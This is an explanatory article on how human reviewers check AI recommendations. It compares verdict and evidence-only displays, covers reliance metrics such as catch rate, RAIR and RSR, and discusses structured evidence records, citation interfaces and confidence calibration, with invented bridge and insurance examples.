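# Separating an AI System's Evidence from Its Conclusion in Human Review

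## What a reviewer is shown, and how to tell checking from agreeing

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system examines a case and recommends an answer, and a person, the *reviewer*, must accept, change or reject it. Reviewers include loan officers, caseworkers in benefits agencies, radiologists who use software that marks suspected tumors, and people whom AI companies pay to check whether a chatbot's statements are true. Organizations usually keep a reviewer to catch the AI's mistakes.

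Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes human review as the default safeguard in US proposals for AI in government, and warns that policymakers may "confuse human presence with human judgment." A caseworker who approves every recommendation without reading it will not catch any errors.

How many errors a reviewer catches may depend on whether they see the AI's answer, the evidence behind it, or both. Researchers have tested whether people find more errors when they see the evidence without the answer. To follow those experiments, readers need terms for what reviewers are shown and a way of counting errors that distinguishes good judgment from mere agreement with the AI.

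### The parts of a recommendation

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, built a fact-checking assistant to help reviewers decide whether a sentence written by Google's Gemini model is accurate. The assistant searches the web, picks out quotations, reasons about them and rates the sentence. The researchers could show or hide each part of its output.

An AI checking the invented sentence "The Alder Street bridge opened in 1932" could show a reviewer five things. The *search results* are the queries the AI ran and the pages they returned, perhaps ten pages about the bridge. The *cited evidence* is the quotations, records or data that the AI presents as bearing on the case, such as a line from a city archive giving the opening date as May 4, 1934. The *rationale*, which studies often call an explanation, is the AI's account of how the evidence leads to its conclusion,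 here that the sentence is wrong because the archive dates the opening to 1934. The *verdict* is the conclusion itself, "inaccurate." The *confidence score* is a number or label for how likely the verdict is to be right, such as "medium (70%)."

Verdicts and evidence take different forms in other fields. In radiology, the verdict might be "malignant" and the evidence a region of the scan. In lending, the verdict might be "refuse the loan" and the evidence the applicant's repayment record.

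An *evidence-only display* shows the cited evidence and withholds the rationale, the verdict and the confidence score. For the bridge, the reviewer would see the archive's line with a link to the page, and would have to work out what follows from it. The rationale must be withheld because it usually reveals the verdict. For example, a reviewer who reads that the date is wrong can infer that the verdict is "inaccurate." The display is still not neutral, because the AI chose the quotation.

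### Gathering information and making the decision

Researchers who study pilots, controllers and plant operators have made a similar distinction. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. An air traffic display might highlight two aircraft (acquisition), project that their paths will cross (analysis), recommend that one climb (decision), or transmit the instruction to climb (action).

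In the bridge case, the search results and cited evidence belong to information acquisition, and the verdict belongs to decision selection. The rationale is harder to classify because it compares two dates, which is analysis, but also includes the verdict in the sentence that ends "so the date is wrong."

The stages matter here because the effect on people seems to depend on which one is automated. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, drew on this research to interpret their own experiment. They write that automating the gathering of information often improves performance, while automating the decision adds the risk that people will disengage from the task, know less about the case, and become worse at noticing errors or recovering from them. The line between gathering and deciding is less sharp than a four-stage scheme suggests, though. When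 a tool picks three paragraphs out of a long article, the selection already involves a judgment about what matters, and a reviewer who sees only those three may miss an error that another paragraph would have exposed.

### How a review can fail

Suppose the archive's line is about a footbridge of the same name, and the road bridge in the sentence did open in 1932. The AI's verdict of "inaccurate" is then wrong, and a reviewer who accepts it shows *over-reliance*, which means following the AI when it is wrong. *Under-reliance* means not following the AI when it is right, as when the road bridge opened in 1934 but the reviewer still passes the sentence. The *catch rate* is the share of the sentences the AI misjudges that the reviewer judges correctly. If the AI misjudges 20 sentences and the reviewer judges 15 of them correctly, the catch rate is 75%.

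Automation bias and anchoring can both cause over-reliance. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. In a 1992 simulator experiment by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% of them complied despite contrary cockpit indicators. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake. *Anchoring* is the tendency for a number or answer seen first to influence a later judgment more than its information value warrants. For example, a reviewer who would have put the chance of a wrong date at 50% might see "90%" on the screen and settle on 80%, even after learning that the system's scores are close to worthless.

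*Verifiability* is how easily a reviewer can confirm or refute a verdict from what the screen displays. A link to the archive page makes the bridge verdict easy to refute, because the page is headed "Footbridge." The word "inaccurate" alone gives the reviewer nothing to test. *Faithfulness* is whether the displayed evidence and rationale actually produced the verdict. The AI might have classed the sentence as inaccurate because of patterns in its training data and found the archive's line afterwards. A reviewer who checks the line would then not be checking the reason for the verdict.

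*Complementarity* means that a human and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. If the reviewer alone is right 75% of the time and the AI alone 80%, the pair achieves complementarity if it is right more than 80% of the time.

### Two displays with the same score

Reviewers can get the same number of cases right with two displays that have very different effects, so counting correct answers is not enough to judge a display. For example, an AI might be right on 80 of 100 cases that each have two possible answers.

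| | Correct where the AI is right (80 cases) | Correct where the AI is wrong (20 cases) | Total correct | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers without the AI | 60 | 15 | 75 | 75% |
| Reviewers who see the verdict | 76 | 6 | 82 | 30% |
| Reviewers who see only the evidence | 67 | 15 | 82 | 75% |

Both displays raise the number of cases reviewers get right from 75 to 82, above the AI's own 80, so both achieve complementarity. But reviewers who see the verdict get 16 more cases right where the AI is right and 9 fewer where it is wrong. Reviewers who see only the evidence gain 7 correct cases and lose none. The totals don't show this difference, which matters when reviewers are there to catch the AI's errors.

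The total is a weighted average. If *p* is the share of cases on which the AI is right,

$$\text{accuracy} = p \times \text{accuracy when the AI is right} + (1-p) \times \text{accuracy when it is wrong}$$

This gives 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.82 for the verdict display and 0.8 × 0.8375 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.82 for the evidence-only display. The catch rate affects the total less when the AI is more accurate. If the AI is right 95% of the time, a fall in the catch rate from 75% to 30% lowers the total by only about two percentage points.

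The tie also depends on *p* being exactly 0.8. If the other rates stay fixed and the AI is right on only 60% of cases, the verdict display drops to 69% while the evidence-only display stays at 80%. If the AI is right on 95%, the verdict display leads, 92% to 83%. So a display that does better in testing can do worse when the AI meets harder cases. In practice the other rates would change too. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that people tend to over-rely on highly capable systems and under-rely on weaker ones.

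Real experiments produce ambiguous totals like this. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding natural-language explanations to AI advice raised a combined score for appropriate reliance (following right advice and overriding wrong advice) by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on how often people followed the advice did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice, and people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. The researchers caution against interpreting the higher score as a better ability to tell good advice from bad.

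### Planting errors

Splitting accuracy in this way requires knowing which verdicts are wrong, and in everyday work nobody knows that. Experimenters often solve this problem by planting errors. The US Transportation Security Administration tests airport officers in a similar way. Its software projects images of guns and explosives onto X-ray images of carry-on bags to test whether officers spot them, as the agency explains in *Threat Image Projection*.

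Planting errors also lets researchers vary one thing at a time. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 participants accepted or flagged values that an AI had extracted from companies' greenhouse gas reports. The researchers made the first three tables either all correct or all faulty to test how early impressions affect later checking. Monash University's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment in which teachers in Greece all saw the same student work with the same deliberately wrong grade. Some were told that a fellow teacher had given the grade and others that an AI had, so any difference between the groups comes from the label.

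The catch rate on planted errors is less informative when the errors are unrealistic. The weapon images projected into baggage X-rays to test screeners vary a great deal in difficulty and do not always look real. Irons and colleagues' model made no mistakes on the chosen articles, so they prompted it for plausible wrong answers and edited these to match the right ones in format and detail, which may have made them harder to spot than ordinary errors. The frequency of errors also matters, because someone who meets one in every third case is probably more watchful than someone who meets one in a thousand.

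### What an acceptance rate can reveal

The *acceptance rate* is the share of the AI's verdicts that the reviewer accepts. A natural check is to compare it with the AI's accuracy. If 70% of the verdicts are right, a perfect reviewer accepts 70% of them.

Irons and colleagues used this benchmark. Their 162 participants judged facts that an AI had extracted from science news articles, 30% of them wrong by design. One group checked each answer against the full article, another against three retrieved paragraphs, and another against an AI-written explanation. Overall accuracy was 85.7%, 83.1% and 80.8% respectively, with no significant difference between the groups. Acceptance rates, in the same order, were 71.5%, 64.7% and 86.5%. The group with explanations accepted far more than the 70% of answers that were correct, and did significantly worse on the wrong answers.

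Those averages give an approximate catch rate for each group, meaning the share of wrong answers it rejected. The acceptance rate counts right and wrong answers accepted, while accuracy counts right answers accepted and wrong answers rejected. Subtracting accuracy from the acceptance rate therefore leaves the wrong answers accepted minus the wrong answers rejected, and those two must add up to 30 in every 100 answers. The explanation group accepted about 18 wrong answers and rejected 12, a catch rate of roughly 40%. The same calculation gives about 74% for the full article and 81% for the retrieved paragraphs. The catch rate differed twofold, even though overall accuracy differed by only five points, which was not statistically significant.

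An acceptance rate well above the AI's accuracy therefore means the reviewer has accepted some wrong verdicts, but a rate equal to the AI's accuracy doesn't show that the reviewer caught the errors. Schoeffer and colleagues give an example of ten cases in which the AI is right on seven and the reviewer accepts seven. If the reviewer accepts the seven right verdicts, final accuracy is 100%. If the reviewer accepts all three wrong verdicts and four right ones, it is 40%. Someone who accepts 70% of verdicts at random can expect 58%. Schoeffer and colleagues propose scoring a reviewer from 0 to 1 by where the final accuracy falls between the worst and best possible at that acceptance rate. In the invented example, the reviewers who see the verdict accept 90 of 100, so they could get between 70 and 90 cases correct. They get 82 correct, which scores 0.6.

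*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a similar separation, using an ideally rational decision-maker as the benchmark. It defines reliance as the probability of following the AI. It then computes separately the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely and the loss from failing to tell one case from another.

### Why agreement does not prove that reviewers inherit verdicts

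Reviewers may agree with an AI 90% of the time because they are competent, not because they are rubber-stamping. Two judges who are each right on 95% of the same cases must agree on at least 90% of them, even if neither has seen the other's answers. In the invented example, the reviewers who never saw the AI's output match it on 65 cases, 60 where both are right and 5 where both are wrong.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this overlap by asking for an answer before the advice appears. The reviewer judges the case, sees the verdict, and judges again. Cases where the first answer already matches the verdict drop out, because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also stresses, nobody can infer reliance from them. The cases that remain feed two ratios. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the ones where the reviewer starts out wrong and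 the AI is right:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{cases where the reviewer switches to the AI's right answer}}{\text{all cases where the reviewer starts wrong and the AI is right}}$$

Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the ones where the reviewer starts out right and the AI is wrong:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{cases where the reviewer keeps the right answer}}{\text{all cases where the reviewer starts right and the AI is wrong}}$$

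Both would equal 1 for a perfect reviewer. Suppose the unassisted reviewers in the example now see the AI's verdicts and change their minds only when the AI disagrees with them. They start out wrong on 20 of the cases where the AI is right and switch to its answer in 16 of them, so RAIR is 0.80. They start out right on 15 of the cases where the AI is wrong and keep their answer in 6 of them, so RSR is 0.40. RSR is higher than the 30% catch rate because it leaves out the 5 cases that both the AI and the unassisted reviewers got wrong.

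*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports the two ratios alongside cruder measures. On the same data, these cruder measures differ widely. The agreement fraction, which is the share of all final decisions that match the AI, is 90%. The switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements that end in a switch to the AI's answer, is 25 out of 35, or 71%. Accuracy on those 35 cases is 63%.

The ratios can also show that people are not rubber-stamping. When Schemmer and colleagues asked people to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones, the group that saw only the AI's verdicts had an RSR of 72% and a RAIR of 30%. These people mostly kept their first answers, even when they should have switched to the AI's.

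Part of that stubbornness may come from asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. Schoeffer and colleagues note that people can anchor on their first guess, and that many real workflows never ask for one. This affects much of the literature. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments with objective measures of appropriate reliance in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Of these, 20 collected decisions in this sequence, and 20 used novices.

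Asking people how much they trust the system doesn't show whether they are checking its conclusions or just agreeing, because someone can distrust an adviser and still follow the advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated reliance on the AI accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with it. People who used the underlying evidence more reported relying on the AI less, while those who used its explanations more reported relying on it more. These are correlations, so reading the evidence may make people warier, or warier people may read more of it.

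Jain and colleagues avoid the first-guess problem by comparing separate groups. They test whether assisted reviewers do worse than unassisted reviewers on cases where the AI's verdict is wrong. By this test, the verdict display in the invented example causes heavy over-reliance, a fall from 75% to 30%, and the evidence-only display causes none. The comparison works even when the screen shows no verdict to switch to, whereas RAIR and RSR would have to be adapted. But it yields only group averages, so it cannot identify the cases in which a reviewer gave up a right answer. It also sorts cases by the final verdict alone. As Jain and colleagues acknowledge, the AI can reach a wrong verdict from accurate quotations, and those quotations may still help a reviewer.

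## Building a recommendation whose evidence can be inspected

When asked whether an insurer should pay for a canceled trip, a language model will often answer in one paragraph that mixes the wording of the documents, its own reasoning and its conclusion. Designers can instead have it fill in a *record* with a labeled field for each part, so that an interface can show, hide or reorder them.

An invented insurance case shows the difference. A traveler buys a policy on February 9, 2026 for a trip that starts on June 10. She falls ill, cancels, and asks the insurer for $2,400. The insurer's AI examines the policy, her claim form and a letter from a hospital, and gives the reviewer, a claims handler, this summary:

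> Refuse. The customer canceled because of a respiratory illness, and she had received treatment for one in the 12 months before she bought the policy. Clause 4.2 excludes pre-existing illnesses.

The documents bear out the dates and the treatment, and nothing in the summary looks wrong.

### From the question to the verdict

To build a record, the AI starts with the question and the rule that governs it. Here the rule is clause 4.2: "We do not pay for cancellation caused by an illness for which you received treatment in the 12 months before you bought this policy." The AI splits the question into factual claims, or *statements*, each of which can be true or false on its own. Clause 4.2 applies only if three statements are all true: an illness caused the cancellation, the traveler received treatment for an illness in the 12 months before she bought the policy, and the two illnesses are the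 same. If the AI leaves one out, its verdict can be wrong even if the rest of the record has no errors.

A split can also fail by leaving two statements joined. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a service that treats each sentence of a text as a single claim, compares it with a set of reference passages, and cites the passages that support it. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means having a model answer from documents it has looked up.) Given passages that list Kate Winslet in the cast of *Titanic*, the service returns no citation for "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet," because half of the sentence is false. Splitting the sentence into two statements would show a reviewer which half is unsupported, since only the statement about Winslet would receive a citation.

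The AI then searches the documents for each statement, and the record should keep the search terms as well as the passages returned. Jain and colleagues trained their fact-checking model to look for passages that contradict a statement as well as passages that support it, and to continue until it could judge every statement. A search can still miss the decisive passage, especially if its terms come from an answer the AI has already reached. Irons and colleagues built each query from the question and the AI's answer, so a wrong answer brought up the paragraphs whose wording best matched it.

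The AI copies quotations from the passages word for word and notes the document, page and date of each. The main danger is that quotations lose their context. Jain and colleagues' model chose its quotations from search-result snippets, usually a couple of sentences long, so a caveat further down a page might be left out of the record.

An ordinary program can check the quotations by searching the full text of the source for each one, ignoring differences in spacing and punctuation. This takes very little computation and exposes invented and altered quotations. It can wrongly flag accurate quotations from scanned documents, because software that turns images into text misreads letters. A quotation can also pass the check while reversing the meaning of its source. For example, the words "pay for cancellation caused by an illness" appear in clause 4.2 directly after "do not." Requiring whole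 sentences would prevent that error, but a quotation could still leave out an exception in the next sentence.

Jain and colleagues' program also rejected an output if the explanation of any statement cited no evidence, or if the model had selected a quotation and then not used it. The model produced 50 outputs for each sentence it examined, and on average 33.25 passed. About a third therefore broke at least one formatting rule, although the figure doesn't show how many contained a false quotation.

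After the check, the AI labels each quotation as supporting the statement, opposing it or irrelevant to it. A common mistake is to treat a passage as support just because it is on the right subject. In an example in Google Cloud's documentation, the sentence "It was released in 1997" cites a passage about *Titanic* whose only date is 1912, the year of the shipwreck. This may be a slip in the documentation, but a program that only compares quotations with their sources would not detect it, because the passage is real.

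Labels can also expose conflicts between quotations. Jain and colleagues published a sample record, without such labels, on whether strawberries are a good source of vitamin C. Its summary gives the vitamin C content as 58.8 milligrams per 100 grams and an adult's daily need as 40 milligrams. Another quotation in the record gives a general range of 5 to 50 milligrams per 100 grams. At the bottom of that range, 100 grams would supply an eighth of the daily need. The summary doesn't mention the discrepancy, and the verdict is "accurate" with 95% confidence. The verdict may well be right, but a reviewer would want the lower figure marked as opposing evidence.

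The AI then writes out its inference, explaining in a sentence or two how the quotations establish the statement and what it has assumed without evidence. A text search cannot check this step. The inference fails when the AI takes for granted something that the quotations don't show.

The AI issues a verdict only after it has made its findings on the statements. It combines those findings and adds two lists, one of missing evidence and one of facts that would change the verdict. The order matters because a language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on what precedes it. The model's inferences can therefore influence the verdict only if it writes them first; otherwise they can only justify a verdict already given. Even when written first, they may not faithfully reflect how the model reached its verdict.

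The verdict can also affect which record a reviewer sees. Jain and colleagues took the majority verdict among the outputs that had passed the checks. They then took the outputs that agreed with the majority and showed reviewers the one that a second model, trained on people's preferences, scored highest. Reviewers never saw an output that had reached the opposite verdict, except in one experiment that showed an argument for each side.

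### What the reviewer finds in the record

For the canceled trip, the AI's record contains a row for each statement. The program has found every quotation in its source.

| Statement | Quotation and location | Label | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An illness caused the cancellation. | "Admitted May 28 with bacterial pneumonia. Unfit to fly until June 20." Hospital letter, page 1 | Supports | She could not have flown on June 10. |
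| 2. She received treatment for an illness in the 12 months before February 9, 2026. | "Mild asthma, inhaler prescribed October 2025." Hospital letter, page 2 | Supports | October 2025 is four months before she bought the policy. |
| 3. The two illnesses are the same. | Both quotations above | Supports | Asthma and pneumonia are both respiratory illnesses. |

The remaining fields apply to the case as a whole.

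| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | Clause 4.2, "Pre-existing illness," policy, page 14 |
| Search terms | "pre-existing," "asthma," "pneumonia" |
| Opposing evidence | None found |
| Missing evidence | A doctor's opinion on whether the asthma caused the pneumonia |
| What would change the verdict | A doctor's statement that the asthma did not cause the pneumonia |
| Verdict | Refuse |

The first two rows are sound. The third is a faulty inference, because asthma and pneumonia both affect the lungs but are different illnesses. The summary obscured this by calling each of them "a respiratory illness". Asthma can make some chest infections more likely, so the two could be connected, but no document in the file records a connection, and the record lists a doctor's opinion as missing. The reviewer rejects the refusal and writes to the hospital. It is too early to pay the claim, because the faulty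 inference shows only that the insurer does not yet have grounds to refuse it.

The reviewer found the error because the AI had put the third statement in its own row and stated its inference plainly. If the AI had written that asthma predisposes patients to pneumonia, the inference would have been harder to dismiss. A reviewer with no medical training might have accepted it, because a record makes an error easier to find only if the reviewer knows enough to recognize it.

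### Toulmin's data, warrant and claim

The British philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of arguments explains why the error was easy to miss in the summary. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the *claim* is the conclusion, the *data* are the facts offered for it, and the *warrant* is the general rule that permits the step from the data to the claim. In Toulmin's example, Harry was born in Bermuda (data), so Harry is presumably a British subject (claim), because people born in Bermuda generally are (warrant). Toulmin also distinguished the *backing* for the warrant, here the nationality laws; the *qualifier*, here "presumably"; and the *rebuttal*, circumstances in which the warrant would not apply, such as both of Harry's parents being foreigners.

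People usually state their data and leave their warrants unspoken. In the insurance case, the quotations from the hospital letter are data, and the verdict is what Toulmin calls the claim. Clause 4.2 is a warrant, and the contract is its backing. But the refusal also needs another warrant, that any two respiratory illnesses count as the same illness. Few people would accept that rule once they saw it written out, because it would mean that a prescription for hay fever excludes a cancellation caused by lung cancer.

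The reviewer can check the data by comparing the quotations with the letter, which a program can also do. To check the warrant, the reviewer must ask whether the rule is true and whether it covers this case. The fields for missing evidence and for what would change the verdict correspond to Toulmin's rebuttal, because they show where the rule might not apply.

The categories overlap more in practice than in Toulmin's diagram. Clause 4.2 is a warrant, but it is also a quotation that the AI found in a document and could have copied wrongly, so the record has a separate field for the rule, with a page number.

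### Source information and judgment in intelligence reports

Intelligence analysts also write for readers who must act on a conclusion and may not have time to repeat the work. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets standards for their reports in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive requires analysts to distinguish the information they have collected from their assumptions and judgments. It defines an assumption as a supposition that frames or supports an argument, and a judgment as a conclusion based on information, analysis and assumptions.

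In the insurance record, the quotations are information, "refuse" is a judgment, and the idea that asthma and pneumonia are the same illness is an assumption. Under ICD 203, analysts should state an assumption openly when an argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap in the information. Both conditions hold here. Analysts should also explain what would follow if the assumption were wrong and, where appropriate, name the *indicators*, signs that would change the judgment. The record's field for what would change the verdict has the same purpose.

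Some of the directive's other requirements would improve the record. Analysts must report significant contrary information, assess plausible alternative explanations, and describe the quality of their sources, including a source's age, expertise, possible bias and access to the facts. The hospital letter is a strong source on the pneumonia, which its author treated, but a weaker one on the asthma if the author took that history from the patient.

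ICD 203 also bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Likelihood is how probable an event is, while confidence is how well supported the judgment is. An insurer's AI might estimate a 60% chance that the asthma contributed to the pneumonia from almost no evidence in the file. A single score of "60%" would not show the reviewer how little evidence supports it.

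ICD 203 is a weaker precedent for withholding the verdict. It requires analysts to present a clear main message at the start of a report, so readers see the judgment before the evidence. The directive separates information from judgment by wording, whereas an evidence-only display removes the judgment from the screen. It is also a professional standard, which does not in itself show that readers of such reports catch more errors.

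### How AI systems came to attach citations

Early systems that cited their sources did so largely to help human reviewers. In December 2021, OpenAI published WebGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model that could search the web, follow links and save passages as references for its answers. People had to judge whether the answers were accurate, and the references spared them from researching every question themselves. In March 2022, DeepMind's GopherCite paired its answers with quotations from web pages or documents, and software restricted the model's output so that each quotation had to match its source. Human raters found the answer plausible and supported by its quotation for 80% of one set of factual questions and 67% of a set that called for longer explanations. DeepMind's researchers warned that a claim with supporting evidence can still be false.

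Developers can now get citations from programming interfaces, but those citations differ in how much they give a reviewer to inspect. Web search tools mostly supply links. OpenAI's web search tool gives the address and title of each cited page and marks the part of the answer that the citation belongs to. Google's search tool for Gemini also links parts of the answer to web addresses, and it returns the search terms. Both tools mark positions only in the answer, so the reviewer has to open the page and find the relevant passage. OpenAI's tool can separately list every address the model consulted. That list is often longer than the list of citations and could show a reviewer which pages the model consulted but did not cite.

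In January 2025, Anthropic introduced a feature that returns quotations from documents the developer supplies. Software splits each document into sentences before the model receives it. Anthropic's *Citations* explains that the model then points to the sentences it is using in a standard format, and software converts the pointers into the quoted text and its location, given as a character range for plain text and a page range for a PDF. Because the model doesn't have to retype the quotation, it has little opportunity to misquote. Anthropic says the citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers" to the documents, but the reviewer must still judge whether the quoted sentences support the claim.

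OpenAI's guide to formatting citations divides the work in a similar way. The model gives a short identifier for the source, and the developer's software finds and highlights the exact place. The developer also chooses how large a unit the model may cite. Citing a whole document is imprecise, but an exact range of lines is harder for the model to get right. OpenAI recommends citing a block, such as one paragraph of a contract, for most systems.

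An insurer that built its record on one of these interfaces would still have work to do. Anthropic's feature cannot cite a scan without extractable text, so it could not cite a hospital letter that arrived as a photograph. Developers who ask for output only in JSON, a common format for structured data, may get few citations or none. Anthropic advises them to request one line per field, convert the lines to JSON afterwards, and check that every field has a value and a citation, because the interface does not guarantee either.

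The citation format has no place for a label marking a source as opposing, an assumption or a missing document, so the developer has to ask for these in the instructions to the model. OpenAI's guide includes one such instruction, to cite sources that disagree and describe the disagreement accurately. The citation format doesn't show whether the model has followed it.

### Choosing what to put on the screen

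A designer with a complete record must still decide how much of it the reviewer sees without effort. A link takes little space and gives access to the whole source, but the reviewer must leave the screen and find the passage, and in earlier studies only a minority of people opened links. Web pages can also change after the AI has read them. A quotation avoids these problems but shows only the words the AI selected. Showing the quotation with a link to its exact place in the source combines the advantages of both, provided the system has stored a copy of the source.

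Putting evidence behind a button may deter reviewers less than putting it on another page. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to accept an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims. Each verdict appeared beside two closed boxes, and clicking a box opened a document the AI had used. About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. The researchers suggest that keeping the documents in the same window reduced the effort of consulting them.

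However, the study's conditions favored opening the documents. Each claim had only two, and after every decision the researchers asked participants what information they had relied on, which may have prompted them to look. A claims handler with 80 files to clear in a day might open fewer. Closed boxes let an organization count how often reviewers open the evidence, although a click doesn't prove that anyone read it.

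The order in which evidence and verdict appear on the screen also matters, and it can differ from the order in which the system produced them. In Jain and colleagues' full display, the statements, explanations, verdict and confidence score all come before the quotations, even though the model selected the quotations first.

Evidence should also come with the name of its source. Warren and colleagues left the names out so that participants' opinions of particular publishers would not influence them. Participants complained that they could not fully trust anonymous documents, and some tried to guess the quality of a source from its formatting and language. They most often looked at its use of statistics, and some found a document more credible because it contained numbers. Naming the source would remove the need to guess, but reviewers might trust a familiar name instead of reading the passage.

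The choice between showing reviewers a passage and showing them the full document depends partly on time. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people who judged an answer correctly took an average of 45.8 seconds with the full article and 33.0 seconds with three retrieved paragraphs. They also rated the work as less demanding with the paragraphs (9.7 versus 11.6 out of 20). But short passages can omit information needed to answer a complex question.

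For example, the definitions on page 3 of the insurance policy include the sentence, "Two conditions count as one illness only if a doctor confirms that one caused the other." The insurer therefore needs a doctor's confirmation before it can refuse, but the sentence contains none of the AI's three search terms. A reviewer who sees only clause 4.2 has to rely on common sense to reject the third inference, but one who sees the search log can notice that the AI never looked up how the policy defines "illness," open the full document and find the rule.

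## How verdicts and confidence scores pull a reviewer's judgment

The record for the canceled trip might open with the line "Refuse (85% confident)." The claims handler can read that line in a second, but checking the three statements beneath it takes several minutes. The handler should take the verdict seriously if the AI is right on 85 of every 100 verdicts with this score, and give it much less weight if the AI is right on only 60. The handler can't tell from the line alone how often the AI is right.

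### Where confidence scores come from

A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability and then picking one. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, turned these probabilities into a score. They sent OpenAI's GPT-4o the words "True or False:" followed by a factual statement, and retrieved the 20 likeliest next tokens. They then calculated

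$$\text{raw score} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{true}) + P(\text{false})}$$

If the model gives "true" a probability of 0.72, "false" 0.18 and everything else 0.10, the raw score is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18) = 0.80. A score near 0 indicates as much confidence as one near 1, because a statement with a 10% chance of being true has a 90% chance of being false. This method suits one-word answers but works less well when a model reasons at length before answering, because the last word then depends heavily on the reasoning just before it. For example, the model may give "refuse" a probability of 0.99 after an argument for refusal that it would not have produced on a second attempt.

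Developers can also ask the model how sure it is, and it writes "85%" the same way it writes any other text. This method, called *self-report*, works with any model and any question, but nothing ties the number to how often the model is right. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, had ChatGPT write invented breast-imaging cases, each with a percentage risk of cancer. Two radiologists changed the percentages they found implausible. Every percentage appeared under the same label, "AI estimated malignancy risk," alongside a statement of the AI's interpretation, so the participating doctors could not tell which numbers the radiologists had changed.

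A third method is to ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and count how often the answers agree. If 40 of 50 attempts end in "refuse," the score is 80%. This reveals verdicts that depend on chance, but it takes 50 times the computation. It also misses any error that the model repeats, so if the model treats asthma and pneumonia as the same illness on every attempt, the refusal scores 100%.

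### What calibration means, and what it leaves out

A confidence score is *calibrated* if it matches how often the AI is right. For example, 80% of verdicts scored 80% should be correct. Raw scores are often not calibrated, and many models are overconfident, meaning their scores exceed their accuracy.

A developer with enough cases whose answers are known can correct the confidence scores. Agarwal and colleagues used a database of 41,969 statements from Wikipedia that other people had already checked. They sorted the raw scores into 200 narrow ranges, calculated the share of true statements in each range, and used that share as the new score. If 70% of the statements with a raw score near 0.80 were true, participants in their experiment would see 70%. An insurer could do the same with old claims if someone had established the right decision on each.

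Calibration alone doesn't make a score useful. In Agarwal and colleagues' database, 65.4% of the statements were true. A program that gave every statement a 65.4% chance of being true would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone find the false ones. The scores must also differ between cases, with most of the AI's errors among the low scores. Even then, one in ten verdicts with a calibrated score of 90% will be wrong, and a reviewer can't tell which from the score.

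A confidence score that is calibrated on one set of cases can also be miscalibrated on another. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, trained a model to find fractures and other abnormalities on X-rays. It did well on laboratory test images but was right on only 12 of 21 hospital examinations. The 94 participating radiographers and students saw its diagnosis with a percentage confidence. A table of error rates from the laboratory images would have misled them about the model's accuracy on the hospital examinations.

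### A formula for the pull

Researchers who study advice often describe a person's final judgment as a weighted average:

$$\text{final judgment} = (1-w) \times \text{own estimate} + w \times \text{AI's estimate}$$

The weight *w* is 0 if the reviewer ignores the AI and 1 if the reviewer adopts its estimate outright. If the researcher knows all three estimates, rearranging the formula gives the weight:

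$$w = \frac{\text{final judgment} - \text{own estimate}}{\text{AI's estimate} - \text{own estimate}}$$

The reviewer of the bridge sentence went from 50% to 80% after seeing "90%". That is 30 of the 40 points between 50% and 90%, so *w* is 0.75.

Whether 0.75 is too high depends on how good the two estimates are. Suppose that neither the reviewer nor the AI errs in a consistent direction, that their errors are unrelated, and that their typical errors (standard deviations) are σ<sub>own</sub> and σ<sub>AI</sub>. The typical error of the average is then

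$$\sqrt{(1-w)^2\,\sigma_{\text{own}}^2 + w^2\,\sigma_{\text{AI}}^2}$$

which is smallest when

$$w = \frac{\sigma_{\text{own}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{own}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{AI}}^2}$$

The table applies this to a reviewer whose own estimates are typically off by 20 points.

| AI's typical error | Best weight | Error with the best weight | Error with a fixed weight of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.80 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
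| 20 points | 0.50 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| 40 points | 0.20 | 17.9 | 22.4 |

A reviewer who gives the AI's advice the best weight benefits a little even from a poor AI, because that weight is small. A reviewer who always moves halfway toward the AI's answer loses part of the benefit of a good AI and, with a poor one, does worse than with no AI at all (an error of 22.4 points against 20). It is therefore rational to take advice, and to take a lot of it from a reliable source. The mistake is to give the advice the same weight, or nearly the same, when the AI's reliability changes.

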